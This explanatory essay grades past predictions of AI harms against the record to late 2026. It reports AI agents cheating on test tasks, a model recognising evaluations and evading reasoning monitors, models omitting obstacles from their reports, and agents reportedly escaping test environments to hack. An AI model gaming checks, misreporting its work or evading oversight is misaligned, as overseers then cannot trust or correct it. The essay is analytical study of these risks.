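Theorists predicted years ago that AI systems would follow the letter of their instructions and mislead the people checking them. According to the summary AI Impacts gave survey participants, Stuart Russell predicted in 2014 that an advanced AI would give people what they literally requested, which might not be what they wanted. Bostrom's takeover story, also from 2014, included an AI that pretends to be nice. Christiano's scenario of tampered cameras combines the two ideas.

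In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 82% of researchers thought it likely or very likely that some of the leading AI systems of 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. They were more doubtful that future systems would take actions to gain power. Of the eleven traits in the survey, it was the only one that the median researcher gave less than an even chance.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), published by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often AI agents cheated in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The theorists were right that such systems would cheat, but their general argument gives no reason to expect one model to cheat almost eighty times as often as another.

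A low rate is also hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get the same rate as one that behaves well everywhere. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's tests, reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

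The deception OpenAI found was often undramatic. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than their predecessor, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

These results come from tests that researchers often design to elicit misbehavior, so the rates don't measure how often models deceive customers or how much harm follows. Faking a result in a test hurts nobody, but in ordinary use it could leave a company relying on software that doesn't work. Tests can also cause harm if the agents escape. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes a journalist's account of AI agents that escaped their testing environments in the summer of 2026 and carried out hacking attacks.

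### Harms the lists left out

Criminals have done several of the things the London participants worried about most. *AI in phishing detection* cites a fake voice call that led to a fraudulent bank transfer of nearly $35 million. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) finds that criminals' use of AI is at an early stage but accelerating, especially in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and images of child sexual abuse.

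Neither the 2018 list nor the London ranking included the production of child abuse images. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* reports that by March 2025, when researchers and practitioners met to discuss recorded AI crimes, some cases involved thousands of criminal images. People have also used deepfake pornography against female politicians in Britain, and Stockwell warns that this could discourage women from standing for election. The lists covered fabricated videos of politicians at length, but as a way to deceive voters, whereas deepfake pornography can do harm even if nobody believes it is real.

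The lists also missed the danger that a chatbot might encourage an unhappy or confused user's worst ideas. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, and says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Even a full record of the conversations might not show which users would have come to harm without the chatbot.

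Brundage and colleagues considered only people who use AI to attack others, which excluded harm that chatbot conversations could cause without anyone intending it. The London workshop was about crime, and its participants gave low ratings to crimes against single individuals, such as AI-assisted stalking, because they thought these could not operate at scale. Chatbots talk to people one at a time but still operate at scale. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to them each week. If, hypothetically, these conversations seriously harmed one user in a million, 500 million users would include 500 victims. None of the top five scenarios in the researchers' survey describes unintended harm from chatbot conversations either.

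Other people did see the danger, though lists that concentrated on attackers had no category for it. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote a simple chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s, warned in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that even brief contact with such a program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. In a 2023 editorial, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether the new chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis.

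### Disasters and takeover

In 2025 Miles Brundage, who had led the work on the 2018 list, made the bolder prediction that the year would bring AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this "likely false" because there was no strong sign that it had come true. Most of the other 2025 forecasts in that collection also overestimated AI. The collection warns of a selection effect, since people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish notable short-term predictions.

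Brundage wrote about capabilities that *could* cause such an incident. These may exist for some time before anyone uses them, so the lack of a disaster in 2025 doesn't prove him wrong, though the forecast failed if it is read as predicting an actual catastrophe that year. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, appeared in April 2026, a little over three months after his deadline, so a generous grader could call the forecast slightly early.

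Almost nobody expected today's AI models to take over the world, and they have not. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the testing organisation METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

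If METR is right that current models are too weak to take over, the absence of a takeover so far gives little evidence about more capable systems. Such weak models would not take over whether or not their goals were safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the absence of a takeover should barely change anyone's opinion of Bostrom's story or Christiano's.

### Sorting the stories

| Outcome | Failure story | Record by December 2026 |
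|---|---|---|
| Judged plausible and occurred | Criminals imitate a trusted voice to steal money | One transfer of nearly $35 million |
| Judged plausible and occurred | Criminals use AI for phishing | Accelerating by 2025 |
| Judged plausible and occurred | AI systems cheat on their tasks | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs in one set of tests |
| Judged plausible and did not occur | AI disinformation decides elections in 2024 | No conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect |
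| Judged plausible and did not occur | AI causes hundreds of deaths or billions in damage in 2025 | Forecast of such capabilities graded "likely false" |
| Not on the lists but occurred | People use AI to make child abuse images | Thousands of images in some cases |
| Not on the lists but occurred | Chatbots encourage delusions or suicide | Alleged by nine states and in private suits |
| Unresolved | Terrorists use driverless vehicles as weapons | The London ranking covers the years to 2034 |
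| Unresolved | AI takes control from humans | Models probably not yet capable enough |

The table can't provide a likelihood ratio for experts' judgments because it lists prominent cases and includes no stories that experts dismissed and that never happened. The London ranking could supply such cases. Its lowest group includes art forgery and small robots that enter homes through the letterbox to help burglars. Someone could grade every crime in the ranking in 2034 and check whether those in the top group happened more often than those in the bottom group. The workshop's separate achievability ratings would be best for this, since they come closest to plausibility.

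Some stories would be graded differently if a grader read them more broadly. If the disinformation story means only that campaigns use AI to deceive voters, it came true. The computer scientist Hany Farid made a prediction so broad that a single misled voter would make it true. In August 2024 he wrote that AI misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election", though nobody knew how much (Farid and McIsaac (2024), in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*).

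Whether the robot assassin story came true depends on how broadly it is read. A literal match would need a cleaning robot, a ministry and a bomb. If any attack with a cheap commercial robot counts, the story had come true before it was published, since Brundage and colleagues mention that the Islamic State was already launching attacks with hobby drones. The fairest reading is somewhere between these two, perhaps any killing in which a robot picks out its victim without human control. A grader should choose the reading before looking at the record.

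### What incident databases miss

The record itself is incomplete. WIRED's database had 78 cases from the 2024 elections, while a list from the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, had 133. Comparing two such lists can give a rough idea of how many cases both missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both

The overlap between the lists isn't published. If 60 cases appear on both, the estimated total is 78 × 133 / 60, or about 173. The lists would contain 151 different cases between them, so about 22 would be missing from both. With an overlap of only 40, about 88 would be missing. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Famous deepfakes probably get onto both, which makes the estimate too low. The German Marshall Fund began collecting in September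 2023, so a proper comparison would first remove its earlier cases.

Comparing predicted failures with recorded ones cannot reveal the kinds of case that everyone misses. Blackmail victims often keep quiet, and the people behind successful influence campaigns don't announce them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by OpenAI that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented journalists. Legitimate outlets had published some of the material. OpenAI could detect the operation because it ran on OpenAI's own service. Operatives who ran a free model on their own computers would leave no record with an AI company.

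It can also be unclear whether AI played a part in an incident. In a 2017 survey that Brundage and colleagues cite, 62% of people at a computer security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Nobody can check that forecast with confidence, because the traces of an attack often don't show whether it came from a person, a simple script or an AI. Records can also include cases that didn't involve AI. Kapoor and Narayanan found that WIRED's database had listed a video with a hired actor as AI-generated.

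These gaps affect stories about private harm more than stories about public deception. A database will probably include a convincing fake of a president, because journalists look for such fakes and it has to be public to work. A chatbot's conversation with a suicidal teenager is private, and outsiders may learn of it only if the family finds the messages and goes to court. A count of recorded incidents will therefore make experts who warned about public deception seem more accurate than those who warned about private harm, even if both groups were equally right.

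### Warnings that change what happens

A prediction can also fail because people acted on it, as many did before the 2024 elections. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counts 20 American states with laws on AI-generated election misinformation, 15 of which passed them in 2024. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election in the campaign's last weeks. The consultant behind the imitation of Biden faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated what he did. People who had warned of an AI election disaster could reasonably claim some credit for its absence.

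If precautions prevented a predicted disaster, the disaster should be more likely without them. Language models provide one rough test. In 2019, OpenAI held back the most capable versions of GPT-2, partly because it feared they would produce misinformation, and no flood of misinformation followed. Meta released the far more powerful LLaMA openly in 2023, and Kapoor and Narayanan have still seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with it. So withholding GPT-2 probably didn't prevent a flood of misinformation.

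The 2026 midterms were another test. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) quotes an expert who wanted social media platforms to renew the election-safety commitments they made in 2024. Ahmed found that chatbots would still make fake election images weeks before the vote. Campaigns spent far more on AI advertisements, but the advertisements had no obvious effect on the result. This is only weak evidence that the original fear was exaggerated, because many of the state laws remained in force and voters had had two more years to learn to distrust what they see.

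Forecasters can make such disputes easier to settle by giving separate probabilities with and without precautions, as Saeri and colleagues' panel did, but events will test only one of the two. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 30% chance without precautions and a 10% chance with them. If people take the precautions and no disaster happens, the 10% forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.01, but the 30% forecast, which was the actual warning, can't be scored.

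Warnings can also help cause the harm they describe. During Britain's 2024 election, people accused a real candidate of being an AI invention because his photograph looked edited, and he received online abuse. Stockwell blames exaggerated talk about AI for creating conditions in which such conspiracy theories thrive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. A prediction that AI would damage trust in elections would then seem correct, even if the warnings had done more damage than the fakes. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing deepfakes to one random group of voters, warnings about deepfakes to another and neither to a third, then asking all three how much they trust the election result.
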